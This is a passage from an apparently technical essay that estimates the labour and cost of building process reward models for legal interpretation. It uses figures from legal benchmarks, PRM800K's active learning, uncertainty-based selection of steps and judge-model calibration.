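| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned, outputs a number | 78.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model with a prompt | 75.69% |

The other seven fine-tuned reward models scored between 62.58% and 71.37%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general models are currently the most reliable choice. This is good practical advice, but the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning hurts performance. No fine-tuned model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the two best beat Qwen3-8B, a prompted model of the same size and family.

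The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs of legal responses. The version that writes a judgement improved to 78.96%, while the version that outputs a number fell to 72.95%. Showing the untrained model the reference answer worked better than either, at 82.26%. Reference answers raised scores by an average of 5.8 points across the five models tested with and without them. The gain was 9.4 points for decisions such as predicting a sentence, but only 2.4 for analysing facts and arguments, the category closest to interpretation, and 0.6 for drafting documents.

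The benchmark provides little evidence about scoring individual steps. The researchers instructed the students to compare mainly the final outputs, and to consider the reasoning only when those were close. They also dropped any pair on which the student disagreed with the automatic preference, so many debatable comparisons are missing. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time overall and 65% on analysis, though the 65% figure probably comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

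### Hours and dollars

The cost of building a PRM for interpretation depends mostly on how many steps people label and how long each label takes. PRM800K has about 800,000 step labels, which would take about 6,700 hours of work at 30 seconds per label.

Interpretive steps take more people and more time to judge than mathematical ones. If three experts each spend two minutes on a step, judging 800,000 steps takes 80,000 hours, or roughly 44 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $8 million.

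Published projects provide some figures to replace these assumptions. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations in China, two experts each labeled 800 requests for advice as complete or underspecified. Each took 15 hours, or about 68 seconds per request, at $15 an hour. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark, experts revised or evaluated 80 questions and answers for about $75. The researchers estimated that this took 2.5 hours, or just under two minutes per item.

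Other projects report hourly rates but no comparable figure for time. *DLawBench* (2026) paid legal experts about $40 to $60 an hour to validate its judges. *JudgmentBench* (2026) valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at a partner firm. The table leaves out the $1,000 rate, which would bring the cost to $80 million. It applies the other figures to three judgements on each of 800,000 steps.

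| Basis | Time per judgement | Hourly rate | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 120 seconds | $100 | 80,000 | $8.0 million |
| *LexPilot* | 68 seconds | $15 | 45,000 | $0.7 million |
| *KoBLEX* | 113 seconds | $30 | 75,000 | $2.3 million |
| *DLawBench* | 120 seconds (assumed) | $40–60 | 80,000 | $3.2–4.8 million |
| *JudgmentBench* | 120 seconds (assumed) | $125 | 80,000 | $10.0 million |

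Pay rates vary far more than labelling times, partly because wages differ between countries. Labellers have to understand the language and the setting of the instructions, so a team can't choose them on rate alone.

Two minutes may also be too short. The *LexPilot* experts gave only a yes-or-no verdict, whereas in the labelling process suggested earlier, people also cite evidence and read each other's reasons. If that takes five minutes, the total rises to 200,000 hours, or $20 million at $100 an hour. Other legal annotation has taken longer. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) reports 55 minutes to annotate an item and 20 to verify it, and *PLawBench* (2026) reports an average of three hours to create each legal question. Those projects produced much more than a single label, so their times are better guides to writing test cases than to labelling steps.

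Some labels also go unused, and disagreements take extra time to settle. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on 800,000 of them, after excluding quality-control labels and unfinished tasks. A similar loss would add about 36% to the cost. For *ACORD* (2025), a dataset of contract clauses, three people rated each item and a panel of three to six lawyers resolved disagreements.

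Nobody knows, however, whether a PRM for interpretation needs 800,000 labelled steps. With 80,000, labelling would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000 under the original assumptions. The expert-panel test would cost only about $17,000 at the same rate of $100 an hour, since ten experts each judging 500 steps at two minutes per step would need about 167 hours.

### Why PRM800K's saving doesn't carry over

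Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K using active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. This made the dataset more useful for its size than choosing solutions at random would have. In the main phase of the project, they sampled many solutions to each problem, ranked them with their latest PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all.

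When the PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it has misjudged at least one step, so labelling that solution is likely to teach it something. The researchers estimate that selecting solutions this way makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

That estimate comes from a simulation in which the large PRM again replaced human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then built training sets from the most convincing solutions with wrong answers (80%) and the most convincing of the rest (20%). They compared how quickly performance improved as they added data, with and without this selection. Performance with the largest training set fell slightly below the trend, and retraining the small PRM between rounds was unstable and brought no benefit.

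For the shared folder, a team could rank responses by score but couldn't pick out the wrong ones. If it labelled the highest-scoring responses, most would probably be good, and the labels would mainly confirm what the PRM already predicted. Using the most common reading as a substitute answer key would be worse, because labellers would mostly see arguments for "old by date" and would miss bad arguments for "superseded".

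Without the saving, a team might need 2.6 times as many steps to learn as much, or about 2.1 million steps, which would cost $21 million under the three-expert assumptions. The ratio could be quite different for interpretation, but the $8 million figure shouldn't include a saving that depends on an answer key.

### Reusing criteria

Writing general criteria once, as in the six-item rubric for the folder, would avoid much of the cost of writing a separate rubric for every instruction. *LexRubric* (2026) paid each expert $44 to $74 to write a reference answer and criteria for one legal question, and used three experts per question. At that rate, 10,000 instructions would cost $1.3 million to $2.2 million before anyone scored a response. For *ProfBench* (2025), which covers several professions, annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the task and its 15 to 60 criteria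 and assessing responses.

However, general criteria may miss what matters in a particular case. Huang and colleagues asked five judge models to write a short rubric for each legal question before comparing the responses. Four models' scores changed by no more than 1.3 points, while Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.65% to 71.83%. The researchers think the models wrote generic criteria about clarity and completeness that overlooked the legal issues. The folder rubric is more specific, since it covers whether the evidence favours one reading over another. Someone still has to judge that for every instruction, so reusing the criteria saves only the work of writing them.

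### Labelling only disputed steps

A team could also reserve its experts for the steps where their judgement is most needed. Duan and colleagues developed a way to choose uncertain mathematical solutions without an answer key. Their PRM has many output heads, which share one language model but score each step separately. If the average score at a step is $\mu$ and the standard deviation between heads is $\sigma$, the step counts as uncertain when

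$$\max(\mu, 1-\mu) < 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma > 0.005$$

A solution is sent for labelling if any step up to the first predicted error is uncertain. With half of the labels, the PRM reached an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as with all of them. QwQ-32B supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that the method needs fewer labels, but not that it saves expert time.

For the folder, this method should skip the fact about the signed copy and select the argument about the client clause. If a fifth of 800,000 steps needed expert judgement, collecting three judgements on each would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million at $100 an hour. Labelling only the unit in which the assistant chooses its reading would be cheaper. PRM800K's 75,000 solutions are a reasonable guide to the number of responses, and labelling one such unit in each would take 7,500 hours and cost $750,000.

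However, the selection rule would need to change. A PRM that has correctly learned that 60% of experts accept an argument will score it at 0.6. The first condition treats that score as uncertainty, so the method would keep requesting labels for similar arguments even though more labels would add little. Disagreement between heads is a better sign that the PRM has more to learn. But Duan and colleagues found that in mathematics either condition alone worked less well than both together, so dropping the first might make the method less effective.

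The method also can't find mistakes that the PRM is confident about. If every head takes "old" to mean old by date, a bad step based on that reading will never reach an expert. The team would have to send experts a random sample of the confident cases as well.

### Calibrating judge models on expert labels

The cheapest option is to have a judge model label most steps and use a small expert sample to measure its mistakes. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) did something similar for questions on American civil procedure in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*. People examined 120 chains of reasoning with about 537 steps. The researchers found this too slow to extend to the whole dataset and then used GPT-4o to assess 875 chains with about 4,844 steps. GPT-4o found about 87% of the errors that people had found.

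The computing cost is small. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of American negligence cases, lists estimated costs of about $1 to $121 for a full run, depending on which commercial model is tested. Having experts judge a sample of 2,000 steps, with three two-minute judgements per step, would add 200 hours of work, or $20,000 at $100 an hour.

A judge's overall error rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Suppose 15% of steps are bad, and the judge flags 87% of those and 10% of the good ones. About 39% of the steps it flags will be good. The expert sample can reveal this problem, but correcting it would require experts to review the flagged steps. Judges that flag too much create more of this work. In *AnnoCaseLaw*, DeepSeek selected more than twice as many sentences as the most selective models but found a similar amount of the reasoning that experts had marked.

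A small sample can also miss errors in one type of argument. If 100 of the 2,000 steps appeal to the user's purpose and the judge gets 20% of them wrong, the estimate of that error rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The team should sample more heavily from the arguments it expects to be difficult.

The 87% figure is probably optimistic for interpretation. Mishra and colleagues had expert answers to the questions and tested the judge on the same chains they had used to define the error types. When the judge had to name the type, it often confused misinterpretation with irrelevance or with invented facts. A judge like that might flag step 2 as wrong without identifying the error as a misreading.

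Training a PRM on cheap labels is also risky. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly at finding errors in mathematics, and concludes that step annotations remain especially important for that task. Calibrated judges, like repeated checks, are best suited to factual steps. Steps that choose a reading would need a much larger expert sample, which would reduce the saving accordingly.
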